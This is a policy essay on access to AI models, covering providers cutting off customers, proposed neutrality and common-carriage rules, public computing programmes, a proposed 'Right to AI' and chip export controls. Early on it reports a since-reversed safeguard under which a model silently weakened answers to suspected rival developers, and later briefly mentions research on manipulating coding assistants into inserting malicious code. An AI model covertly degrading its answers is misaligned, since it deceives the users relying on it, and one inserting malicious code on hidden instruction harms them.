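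Developers have a fair argument for such bans, since cheap copying makes it harder to recover the cost of a model. But a ban meant to prevent copying can also be widened to restrict competition. For example, an engineer at another AI company may want Claude to fix an ordinary programming error, which transfers none of Claude's ability to another model. Press reports in January 2026 said that Anthropic had stopped xAI from using Claude through Cursor. Ramzanali and Rajan object that Anthropic blocked a customer of Cursor, which was itself Anthropic's customer.

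Fable 5 raised a harder problem because Anthropic's original safeguards let the model silently weaken its answers to users who seemed to be training rival models. Anthropic later reversed this, and the system now normally tells users when it downgrades a request.

The reversal matters because a customer who is refused can complain or use another model the same day, while one who unknowingly receives worse answers may spend weeks looking for an error in their own work. The filter could also have mistaken a university researcher with a harmless project for someone building a rival, and the researcher would not have known there was anything to appeal. One advantage of a secret restriction is that it doesn't help people trying to copy the model learn how to avoid detection. That might justify some secrecy about how the filter works, but it hardly justifies selling someone a worse product without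 telling them.

### The Vanderbilt neutrality rule

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality duty, which would legally require providers to serve customers without unjust discrimination in access, price or quality. They model it on net neutrality, the principle that a broadband company should not slow down websites that compete with its own services. Their draft statute would cover anyone who offers a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks) across American state lines or from abroad, and any company that controls such a provider. It has no size threshold. An earlier bill on large technology platforms, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have applied only to services designated by two federal agencies.

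The general rule forbids "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers. It covers prices, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to model versions. The wording comes from the law that has governed American telephone companies since 1934. The rule also bars a provider from favoring customers it owns or has invested in. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, so the rule would stop OpenAI from serving Harvey better than other legal software companies.

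The draft also forbids a provider to:

- sell a model only in a bundle with products the customer doesn't need;
- give scarce computing to its affiliates first;
- charge customers for switching to another model or using several at once;
- use confidential information from a customer's application to compete with it.

The last ban addresses a common fear among start-ups that a provider could use its logs to find the fastest-growing applications, then build its own versions of them. When a reporter asked Anthropic's chief product officer about competing with customers, he called it a "delicate question for all of the labs".

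Providers would also have to publish all their prices, including discounts, and their rules for refusing service and giving priority. A small firm could then see whether a larger competitor pays less per token, which private enterprise contracts now conceal. Providers could still charge more for faster or better service, as long as the differences were reasonable.

Ramzanali and Rajan say that under their rule Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf, charged it more or slowed it down. This is probably right, but the draft doesn't define "similarly situated", and Anthropic would have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was unlike its other customers. Anthropic's argument is weak, since OpenAI did not own Windsurf then and never did. OpenAI would have had a much better case against Cursor, whose new owner included two businesses that had broken OpenAI's terms. A court could reasonably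 protect Windsurf and not Cursor, but until courts had ruled on a few such cases, neither AI companies nor their customers could be sure what the law required.

The draft is also unclear about whether it covers a provider's own staff. Its stated principle covers the provider's "own uses", but the statutory text refers to customers. The draft would probably require Anthropic to treat Windsurf as well as it treats Claude Code, but it might not apply to the thousands of dollars of AI that an OpenAI researcher uses each day while paying customers wait.

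### Common carriage and the rest of the toolkit

English courts have imposed rules of this kind on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century, requiring them to accept travellers without unjust discrimination. A traveller who arrived at night could seldom look for another inn, so the innkeeper had power over him even if the next town had several. American law later placed similar duties on railways and telephone companies, which lawyers call common carriers.

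A common carrier must treat similar customers alike and serve anyone who makes a reasonable request, at a reasonable price. A carrier that is full can turn people away, but it may not use the shortage as an excuse to drop a customer it dislikes. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had to show that it was short of capacity and had rationed it fairly among its customers.

Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, the legal scholars with whom Goldstein and Salib disagree about natural monopoly, proposed a broader toolkit in a 2024 article, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They worry about high prices, poor service and harm to businesses that build on AI models. (Both commented on the Vanderbilt proposal, so its support for their ideas is not independent.) Their tools would have affected Windsurf in quite different ways:

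| Rule | What it requires | Likely result for Windsurf |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality duty | Equal treatment of similar customers | Keeps Claude, unless a court accepts that the expected sale made it a different kind of customer |
| Common carriage | Service to anyone who reasonably asks, at a reasonable price | Keeps Claude, probably even if OpenAI buys it |
| Structural separation | Companies that make models may not own the applications built on them | OpenAI cannot bid for it, and Anthropic has no coding agent to favour |
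| Open access | Owners must let others use an essential facility on the same terms as themselves | Gets the same models as Claude Code, at the same time |
| Rate regulation | A public body sets or approves prices | No help by itself, because Anthropic refused to sell at any price |
| Interoperability | Common technical standards that let products work with many models | Replaces Claude more easily, but still loses it |

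Structural separation would do the most to remove the conflict of interest but also the most damage. Taken literally, it would force OpenAI to give up ChatGPT, an application built on its own models. IDC also points out that a company can get better performance by designing a coding agent and a model together. A milder version would let Anthropic keep Claude Code but make it a separate business that buys Claude on the same terms as everyone else. Regulators could then compare Claude Code's terms with those other customers get, although Anthropic would still profit if Claude Code did well.

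Rate regulation and a duty to serve depend on each other. A provider that must serve a competitor can quote a price nobody would pay unless its prices are controlled, and a provider that dislikes the approved price can refuse the customer unless it has a duty to serve. A neutrality duty is a simpler alternative to setting prices, because a provider that charges one customer an absurd price would have to charge similar customers the same. This works well if the provider has many independent customers whose business it wants to keep, but poorly if it would be content to lose them all to its own product.

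Interoperability, by contrast, needs no regulator to judge whether a refusal was fair, and coding tools already let users choose among many models. But it only makes it easier for customers to leave a provider. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that European rules on switching cloud providers have the same limit, since they don't protect customers whose provider drops them.

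### Whether competition already protects customers

The obvious objection to all these proposals is that several companies sell good models. Cursor's experience supports this objection. Anthropic offered it more access to Claude on the day OpenAI gave notice, and OpenAI returned within about three months on terms both companies accepted. Market shares have also moved quickly. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that OpenAI's share of business spending on model APIs fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's reached 40%.

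Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a market can have a "serial monopoly", in which one company after another leads for a few months and can exploit its customers during that time. A change of leader does not revive an application company that failed in the meantime. This is a good point about start-ups that need the best model, but it applies less to those that can manage with a slightly worse one, because the leader's rivals can match an earlier model cheaply.

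The better argument for regulation is that all the main suppliers compete with the coding tools they supply. OpenAI has Codex, Anthropic has Claude Code, Google has Antigravity and SpaceX has Grok Build. An independent coding tool that loses one supplier must buy from another competitor. In 2025 the three largest providers had 86% of the market for models used in coding. Open-weight models are the main alternative, and they are now good enough for many coding tasks.

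Cursor is also an unusual customer. It belongs to a company with its own models, a large supply of chips and plenty of lawyers, and it had negotiated a contract that guaranteed notice. Windsurf got five days' notice. The two disputes show that a customer's protection against losing access depends on its bargaining power. They don't show that AI companies routinely drop their customers, and in a market this large they are weak evidence for treating the whole industry as a utility.

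A narrower rule might therefore achieve much of the benefit. The law could require large providers to give business customers 90 days' notice before ending service for a commercial reason, and to supply new models on normal terms during that period. Windsurf would have had time to adapt its product, and by the end of the period Anthropic would have known that OpenAI was not buying Windsurf. Cursor's users would have had access to Astra when it came out. Small providers with little market power could be exempt, whereas the Vanderbilt draft would place all its duties even on a start-up offering its first model.

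### Prices, profits and investment

Goldstein and Salib regard a temporary leader's high profits as a reward for research. A regulator who removed those profits might slow the progress that makes AI cheaper. Traditional rate regulation also lets a utility recover its costs and earn a fair return on its investment, so it has little reason to cut costs and some reason to build more than it needs.

An even more basic problem with rate regulation is that AI prices fall too quickly for it. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of ability fell 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would drop almost sevenfold while a regulator spent nine months studying costs and approving a price. Customers might then pay far more than they would have under competition. Price controls would probably do harm now, but they could make sense later if one company gained a lasting lead and prices stopped falling.

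This objection is weaker against a neutrality duty, which sets no prices. The duty could still reduce some investment, because a provider that must offer every customer the same models and speed as its own applications will earn less from those applications. Publishing every discount may also weaken competition, because providers have less reason to cut prices if competitors can respond before the cut wins any customers. Disclosing discounts only to a regulator would avoid most of that risk.

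But uncertainty about access also deters investment by the companies that build on AI models. About half of the start-ups in some recent groups at Y Combinator, a start-up programme, made AI applications. Investors will put less money into such a company if its supplier can end the business in five days or copy its product. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, but a rule against sudden cut-offs and misuse of customers' information would cost providers fairly little, so the case for it doesn't depend on a precise measurement.

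### Writing a safety exception

A duty to serve every customer includes dangerous ones. An innkeeper who must admit every traveller takes a small risk, but an AI provider that had to sell its best hacking model to every applicant could help cause a disaster. Any neutrality rule therefore has to let providers vet customers and cut them off quickly.

Ramzanali and Rajan intend to allow this, but their draft is badly worded. The relevant section lists things the law does not "require" a provider to do. The first, sensibly, is to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or named on certain government lists. The last is to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this means a provider need not protect against fraud, not that it may refuse a customer in order to prevent it. A court would probably see what the drafters meant, but a company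 sued by a suspected criminal would want clearer wording.

The exception for government lists has another weakness. It covers any entity the federal government has identified as a national security risk, so an administration could remove a company's right to equal treatment by listing it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials may use a security label against a company after a dispute over contract terms.

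A better exception would say directly that a provider may refuse, limit or suspend service when it has specific evidence of a serious risk of harm. It could attach these conditions:

- The provider applies the same standard to its own products and to companies it has invested in.
- It tells the customer what it has restricted and why, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
- It may act at once in an emergency, but must justify the decision to an independent reviewer within two weeks.
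- Harm to the provider's own sales does not count as a safety risk.

Under these conditions, Anthropic could have kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, because the danger was specific and it could have applied the same test to everyone, but it could not have cut off Windsurf, because it never suggested that Windsurf was dangerous.

Harder cases would remain, because the same restriction often serves both safety and commercial motives. OpenAI's notice to Cursor mentioned a new level of accountability for how people use Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. If OpenAI had carried out the cut-off, it would also have removed its models from a leading alternative to Codex. Restrictions on building frontier models are even harder to judge. An AI system that speeds up AI research may be dangerous in anyone's hands, but a company that reserves such a system for itself also gains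 a lead over its competitors. A reviewer can't read executives' minds, but if a developer says a capability is too dangerous for outside researchers, the reviewer can check whether the developer's own researchers work under similar limits.

A provider could also abuse the exception without refusing anyone. It could demand security audits that only large companies can afford, take months to review a competitor's application, or set its filters so broadly that they interrupt a competitor's product every few minutes. Publishing review deadlines and how often the filters block each kind of customer would make these tactics easier to detect.

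Customers could abuse the rule too. A company that sells hacking tools might sue whenever a provider restricted it, and a provider afraid of large damages might keep serving customers it had good reason to distrust. The law should therefore let a provider act on reasonable evidence, without proving the customer guilty. A provider that makes an honest mistake should only have to restore access and pay modest compensation, while deliberate discrimination could carry a much heavier penalty.

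Even a perfectly enforced duty to serve would help only customers who can pay. A university laboratory or a small charity could have the same right to buy Claude as everyone else and still be unable to afford it.

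## Public computing and the proposed "Right to AI"

Governments can help people whom the market leaves out in two main ways. They can supply computing themselves, as a public option alongside private services, or they can entitle each person to some amount of AI and leave the supply to others. Several governments have tried supplying computing. The entitlement is still mostly a proposal, and its most prominent supporter is OpenAI, which would be one of the suppliers.

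### Public computing in the United States, California and India

| | NAIRR (United States) | CalCompute (California) | IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Equal to about 5,000 H100 chips at the start, mostly part-time | None yet | More than 38,000 chips of various kinds |
| Who can apply | US researchers and educators, some small firms | Undecided | Start-ups, small firms, researchers, students, government bodies |
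| Price | Free | Undecided | Advertised at about ₹65 (under $1) per chip-hour |
| Uptake | About 900 research teams and educators in 2.5 years | None | 237 projects by August 2026 |
| Status in late 2026 | Becoming permanent, but without its own law | Volunteers are writing the plan | Expanding, with many chips idle |

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, launched the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR arranges for researchers to use computers that federal agencies, universities and companies provide. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that it also gives out tokens and credits, so some users get access to companies' models as well as chips. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) promises to treat applicants equally, whatever the size or funding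 of their institution.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's initial capacity equalled about 5,000 Nvidia H100s, chips widely used for AI. Most of the computers providing that capacity were also used for other work. CSET put the total computing set aside for AI projects at about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which the full capacity could perform in about ten days. Companies have donated more computing. The cloud company Voltage Park gave a million H100-hours, according to NSF, equivalent to about 114 chips running for a year.

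Many useful projects fit within these limits. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a model that identifies crop pests and another that helps plan radiotherapy for cervical cancer. A team in Louisiana used NAIRR to show that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting malicious code. Companies that sell such assistants are ambivalent at best about funding that kind of research.

NAIRR was due to expire in January 2026 (GovExec, 2026), but NSF is now making it permanent. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. Senators from both parties have reintroduced a bill to establish NAIRR in law, MeriTalk reports. Until Congress passes such a bill, NAIRR depends on NSF's budget and on companies' willingness to keep contributing.

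CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, has no computers. The state's 2025 AI safety law, Senate Bill 53, called for a consortium of 14 members to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California. The text, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a report by 1 January 2027 on costs, governance and a process for choosing users. But that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and CalCompute was missing from the state budget in May 2026. Volunteers who had been working with the responsible agency then formed a consortium, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026), and appealed for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund to write the report.

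In November the agency recommended building CalCompute as a publicly owned resource, funded by a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent safety auditors. Outside researchers could use it to test advanced models, but they would also need access to the models themselves. A researcher with a thousand chips can run an open-weight model however they like, but can examine Claude or GPT only as far as Anthropic or OpenAI allows.

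Echelman (2026) reports in *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* that some Californian colleges are building data centres and AI tools to rival ChatGPT, while continuing to work with commercial providers.

### Idle chips in India

India has the largest of the three programmes. In March 2024, its government approved ₹104 billion (a little over $1 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. The state mostly subsidises the use of private cloud companies' chips rather than buying its own. The companies bid to supply them, the lowest bid for each kind of chip sets the price, and the state pays part of an approved user's bill, usually 40%.

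By March 2026 the IndiaAI Mission had 38,231 GPUs and 190 approved projects, according to *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026). Of those projects, 78 were from government bodies, 76 from start-ups and small firms, and 36 from academics, early-stage researchers and students.

The advertised price of ₹65 an hour understates the cost of a top chip. The average winning bid was about ₹115, which a 40% subsidy reduces to ₹69. An H100 costs around ₹140 before the subsidy and ₹84 after it, which is still cheap by world standards.

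Even so, most of the chips appear to be idle. Suppliers had committed 33,099 chips, of which IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. These figures come from a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers, which the Economic Times reported and the website veda.ng relayed. The government has not published them, but in October an official said there was "not enough uptake", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government is therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. It will itself buy five years of computing time on the next 10,000 chips and pass it on to applicants, so taxpayers will bear the cost if few apply.

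The idle chips are surprising because OpenAI was turning away customers that year for lack of computing. Singh (2026) offers some explanations in *India's AI compute race*. Users can lease chips for only seven days at a time, which could interrupt a longer training run. Many of the chips are better suited to running models than to training them. Allocating chips first come, first served favours institutions that already have staff to write applications. Start-ups also have little use for cheap chips if they can't find good data or experienced engineers.

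Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the state should spend less on computing, whose price is falling anyway, and more on data in India's many languages, which nobody else will collect. The low uptake supports his argument. It is weaker for researchers who need chips this year, since lower prices in 2029 won't help them.

### Sarvam, a publicly supported model

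India also supports companies that build their own models. One of them, Sarvam, has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Press reports relayed by veda.ng say that Sarvam got 4,096 H100 GPUs for six months at a cost of ₹2.47 billion, of which the state paid ₹987 million, or 40%. However, Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that chosen model builders would pay nothing.

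In return, the government may receive 1–2% of the company. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* mentions a funding round that values Sarvam at $1.5 billion. At that valuation the stake would be worth $15–30 million, more than the reported subsidy of roughly $10 million, so taxpayers might profit. But a 2% shareholder doesn't decide who may use a model or on what terms, and companies in the programme keep the intellectual property. The benefit to the public depends mainly on whether the company publishes the weights. The government chose Sarvam to build an open-source model, and if the weights stay public, Indians can keep running it whatever happens to the company.

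### How small public supply is

In March 2025 the Indian government claimed that 18,693 chips, about half the number it has now, amounted to two-thirds of the computing power behind ChatGPT (the claim is preserved in World Trade Scanner's *AI Report from MeitY*). Whether or not that was accurate, public programmes now have only a tiny fraction of a frontier company's computing power.

Anthropic's computing bill of nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 is about $109 million a day. NAIRR's five-year award for its operations centre equals about eight hours of that spending, and the entire five-year budget of India's programme equals about ten days. The NAIRR comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the award pays for staff and services while NAIRR's partners contribute the chips.

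Comparing chips gives a similar result. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each H100 or its equivalent, Anthropic's spending would keep about 1.5 million of them running around the clock. India's programme has about a fortieth as many chips, and NAIRR began with about a three-hundredth.

Public programmes on this scale can support academic research, train students and run good open-weight models for people who could not otherwise afford them, but they can't train a model that rivals the newest Claude.

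### The "Right to AI" and universal basic compute

In April 2026, OpenAI published a twelve-page paper on how governments should prepare for superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. One section proposes a "Right to AI". According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the section compares access to AI with campaigns to spread literacy or bring electricity and the internet to remote places, and calls for free or low-cost options. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*, from the newsletter hybridhorizons, reports that the section names workers, small businesses, schools, libraries and underserved communities.

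OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", which is a fair description of the proposed "Right to AI" in particular. A right to electricity has force when a utility must connect any household that requests service. OpenAI's proposed right is closer to a goal for policymakers, who would decide how to widen access and how much of it to subsidize.

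Sam Altman had suggested something more definite in 2024, when he wondered on a podcast whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income, as TechSpot reported. Everybody would get a slice of a future model's computing, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. He gave few details and left the unit unclear, which matters because a fixed number of tokens would lose value quickly as AI got cheaper, whereas a fixed percentage of a company's computing would grow as the company bought more chips. Altman's word "slice" suggests a percentage, which is much more generous.

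*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) makes a moral case for a legal right to access AI. It argues that companies should not sell AI only to those who can pay, because they train their models on texts, images and research that the public produced over centuries. It compares AI with public libraries and points out that the EU's AI Act regulates how providers behave but doesn't guarantee anyone access.

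Their argument shows that the public has some claim on the benefits of AI, but not that the claim must take the form of access. A tax on AI companies would also return something to the people whose work trained the models. Similarly, a novelist who learned to write in a public library owes tax on what her book earns, but she doesn't owe everyone a free copy. They also warn that energy shortages will force providers to restrict access. Their illustration assumes that each phone with AI sends 60 requests a second at peak times, which seems far too high. But the conflict between a right to access and limited energy is real, and such a right would need a rule for sharing what is available.

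Governments can also buy existing subscriptions in bulk. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which began in September 2025, set out to give about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils free access to AI tools, including a version of ChatGPT for education. The same year, a British minister and Altman discussed providing ChatGPT Plus to the whole country, at a reported cost of up to £2 billion, but no deal followed. A $20 monthly plan for all 340 million Americans would cost about $82 billion a year without a discount, though large buyers can negotiate one. California negotiated 50% off Claude for its state agencies in June 2026.

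### What an equal share would buy

If India divided time on its public chips equally among its people, each person would get about 14 minutes on one chip per year, worth ₹15 (less than 20 US cents) at the advertised price. Running all year, the 38,231 chips provide about 335 million chip-hours, or 0.23 hours for each of India's 1.45 billion people.

How far 14 minutes goes depends on the model. Suppose that one chip, serving many people at once, produces 1,000 tokens a second with a small model and 100 with a large one. (Real speeds vary a great deal.)

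| Use | What it takes |
|---|---|
| 500-token answers from the small model | One share buys about 1,660 a year, or four or five a day |
| 500-token answers from the large model | One share buys about 166 a year, or one every two days |
| Agent tasks that write 50,000 tokens with the large model | One share buys one or two a year, even if reading costs nothing |
| Training a model on Sarvam's allotment | The yearly shares of about 78 million people |

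So even a modest public programme could give a whole country a basic chatbot, but dividing the chips equally would leave nobody with enough to build anything. Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY, told Singh that India should concentrate its chips on "a few deserving players" for this reason. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, preferred small allocations that researchers in language technology and safety could get with little paperwork, and more for start-ups that produced results. These aims conflict less than they seem to while 78% of the committed chips are idle, but they would conflict sharply if demand rose.

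### Basic or frontier models

*OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, by Gardels, quotes OpenAI as saying that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models". OpenAI says people should instead have AI that is useful, affordable and private, while developers may need to control some systems for safety.

Limiting the entitlement to basic AI makes sense, because giving every adult an unfiltered hacking model would be unwise and last year's capabilities cost a small fraction of today's. The entitlement would also improve every year at little extra cost, as long as the law defined "basic" relative to current models rather than as a fixed product.

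But AI differs from electricity because some AI systems are better than others. A farmhouse and a factory get the same electricity, though the factory uses far more of it, and a child who learns to read can read the same books as a millionaire. Someone with a right to basic AI would get a worse product than a richer person, which matters most in contests such as lawsuits. A right to AI could address this by guaranteeing better AI to people who face a stronger opponent, much as many countries pay for a defence lawyer in criminal trials but not for help with a business contract.

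### Tradable or personal shares

A share that its owner can sell helps people who don't want to use it. A retired farmer could sell his to a design studio and buy medicine. Researchers could collect donated shares from millions of people, as Altman suggested. Nobody would have to sell, so in principle owners are at least as well off as they would be with a share that only they could use.

If people could freely sell their right to compute, those most short of money would sell first, and the most likely buyers would be the companies that already use the most AI. A few firms could end up holding the computing, leaving poor people with only a little money in return. Something similar happened when Russia privatised its industries in the 1990s. The government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares, but many sold them cheaply for cash, and a small number of investors built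 up large holdings.

Selling the shares serves their purpose if they are meant to raise incomes. But if they are meant to keep power over AI widely spread, people should no more be able to sell them than their votes. A reasonable compromise would let people donate their shares at any time but sell only the current month's, so that nobody could sell twenty years of access to get through a few months of hardship.

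### Access, cash or a stake in the companies

If people are going to sell their compute anyway, the state could give them money instead. Someone who is behind on rent would usually prefer $240 to a year's subscription. Giving people access makes more sense when the government can negotiate a large discount, or when providers are turning away customers who could pay.

The same OpenAI paper also proposes a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and other businesses and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper doesn't specify where the money would come from. Gardels notes that Altman has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size should pay 2.5% of their market value each year in shares. A company worth $1 trillion would contribute $25 billion in the first year, or about $74 in shares for each American. If those shares paid a 3% annual dividend, each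 person would get about $2.20 a year. After ten years of such contributions, however, the fund would own roughly 22% of the company.

Altman has moved in this direction. In 2026 he said that he believed in universal basic income less than he once did and preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", according to the newsletter nicolleweeks. The newsletter objects that real redistribution needs legislation and progressive taxes. A compulsory levy in shares would need legislation too, so the objection applies mainly to voluntary schemes.

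One advantage of a fund over access is that it pays people who have lost their jobs to AI even if they have no use for it. The fund would also give whoever controls it a large vote in AI companies. If citizens controlled the votes, they could influence the rules of access as well as share in the profits. If a minister controlled them, the government would gain another way to pressure the companies. If nobody used them, the existing executives would keep all their power.

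### Whether OpenAI is proposing a right to its own product

In *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, Salvaggio (2026) reads OpenAI's paper as marketing. OpenAI asks governments to treat AI as essential, subsidize it, and speed up the energy projects it needs, so the public would bear costs while companies like OpenAI gained customers. He also points out that OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have created CalCompute. He acknowledges that OpenAI may have objected to state regulation or to the bill's details rather than to public computing.

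The complaint is stronger than Salvaggio makes it, because OpenAI has a free plan, and a government that paid for basic access might be buying what its citizens can already get for free. Buying one company's product for schools also gives that company a generation of customers who have learned to use it.

A proposal can be sound even if its author stands to gain, and appliance makers presumably profited from rural electrification too. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI deserved credit for putting its ideas on paper, though most of them weren't new. The better response to OpenAI's self-interest is to design the right so that it doesn't favour the company. A government could give people credits to spend with any provider, including a public one that runs open-weight models, and limit the credits to what free plans leave out. OpenAI would then have to compete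 for these customers on quality and price.

### Whether a minimum changes who has power

Guaranteeing everyone basic access to AI doesn't limit how much the largest users can have. A person with a guaranteed chatbot still faces companies whose staff each use thousands of dollars of AI a day, and has no say in what the next model will refuse to do. Hybridhorizons describes OpenAI's overall bargain as fast progress at the frontier, ordinary AI for everyone and "enough redistribution to prevent backlash". On that reading, the right might even help keep power concentrated by making people more comfortable living under it.

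This objection is a good reason not to rely on the right alone, but it doesn't justify refusing the right. Literacy didn't abolish the power of governments or employers, but it made them easier to question. OpenAI's paper also proposes audits of the most powerful models and monitoring to stop insiders from using AI to concentrate power. Those measures directly address the greatest access anyone has, and outsiders would need to enforce them. Daniel Romo, who directs the CalCompute volunteers, wants communities to have "some kind of sense of control" over private companies, which free tokens don't provide.

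### When the state is the supplier

Public suppliers can also turn people away. Indian officials decide which start-ups and government bodies get chips. Bruch reports that NAIRR's new centre is aligned with the Genesis Mission, a White House programme for scientific discovery with AI. A project outside the administration's priorities might therefore struggle to get access. A government could also quietly cut off a professor's access for criticising it, and a state that supplied most people's AI could read what they ask, just as a company could.

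Private suppliers offer some protection against this, and they would remain alongside a public option. The state also has obligations that Anthropic doesn't. American public bodies must generally respect free speech and due process when they hand out benefits, and legislators can require them to publish their criteria, give written reasons and allow appeals. CalCompute's law at least requires the consortium to recommend how to choose users before any computing is available. Spreading supply among universities, states and national agencies would also help, since a researcher rejected by one could apply to another.

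In both NAIRR and the Indian programme, the state mostly shares out computers it doesn't own. If a cloud company left, officials could do little except look for another supplier. Owning some chips would reduce this risk, but the state would have to buy equipment that soon becomes outdated.

These programmes also mainly serve people in the country that pays for them. A researcher in Nairobi qualifies for neither NAIRR nor India's subsidy, and a right to AI that the United States gave its citizens would not cover her.

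## Access between countries, from chip licences to open-weight models

A researcher in Nairobi, like most people, depends on AI from abroad. American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, and nearly all of the best AI chips are American designs. A government with authority over these companies or chip designs can influence how much AI everyone else gets. The United States has used its authority over both, restricting exports of advanced chips to China since 2022 and restricting two Claude models for 18 days in June 2026.

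### How a chip licence allocates AI

An export licence is a government's permission to send a product to a particular buyer. A country that can't make advanced AI chips has to import them, so the number it may import limits how large a model its companies can train and how many people they can serve. Chips are easier to control this way than models because only a few factories can make them and inspectors can count them, whereas a copy of a model can cross a border in minutes.

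Most of those factories are outside the United States, and Nvidia's main supplier is in Taiwan. American law applies to them through "foreign direct product" rules, which cover goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), a client note from the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that most advanced chips still depend on some American technology or software, wherever they are made.

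Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes three aims a government can pursue with these licences. It can keep the most powerful systems at home or with close allies (control), sell as much as possible so that the world uses American products (promotion), or trade chips for concessions on other matters (leverage). These aims conflict because every sale gives up some control, and a threat to refuse a sale is credible only if the government is willing to lose the business.

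### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to combine all three aims in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it published on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, France, Japan, Taiwan | No cap | Largely unrestricted |
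| Middle group, most of the world | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025–2027, plus exceptions | Only under licence, or in secure facilities run by American and allied companies |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Almost none | None |

The rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), a score for how much calculation they can do. Each country in the middle group got 790 million points, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* converts to 49,901 H100s, worth about $1.25 billion. Buyers could get more in several ways:

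- A company or university could import up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the country's cap.
- A government that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy could double its cap, according to The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- A company from the middle group that met strict security standards could install up to 100,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027, on top of the cap.
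- An approved cloud company from the United States or a close ally could build data centres in the middle group, but it could keep no more than 7% of its AI computing in any one of those countries and 25% in all of them together. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs at home.

These limits let a country in the middle group use a good deal of AI while making it hard to train a frontier model there. The law firm Gibson Dunn says that BIS, the Commerce Department's export office, meant to keep even the approved local companies about 12 months behind the computing power needed for the most advanced models.

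The cap was the same for every country, so Switzerland's allowance per person was about 160 times India's. Carnegie expected India to use up its allowance quickly. The cap was also fixed in computing power, so it covered 50,000 H100s but only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. Each country would have kept the same allowance but fallen further behind every year. By late 2026 Anthropic was spending enough on computing to run about thirty times one country's allowance.

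The controls on weights applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and they also covered foreign companies. If an Indian company had trained such a model in Mumbai on Nvidia chips, the model would have fallen under American export law. The company could have avoided the controls by publishing the weights, because the rule exempted open models. CSIS warned that this would push countries towards open-weight AI, where Chinese companies were the most active developers.

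### Why the United States dropped the rule

India and Israel complained about being placed in the middle group, and CSIS thought Poland and the Baltic states would bitterly resent it. Malaysia perhaps had the most to lose. CSIS cites a projection that Malaysia's data centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 by 2027, partly to serve Chinese companies. Oracle, an American cloud company, had planned to invest $6.5 billion there and would probably have exceeded the 7% limit.

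Critics also doubted that the rule would achieve its purpose. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* makes that argument in its title, and The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) predicted that trying to create a "two-tiered world order" would probably backfire. In May 2025, just before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

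The rule let any government see how many chips it was allowed to import and what would raise that number, an advantage its critics undervalued. Without a general rule, a country has to rely on separate negotiations, and Carnegie warned that American officials could not handle dozens of these at once. The Biden administration had taken months to help arrange a single deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates.

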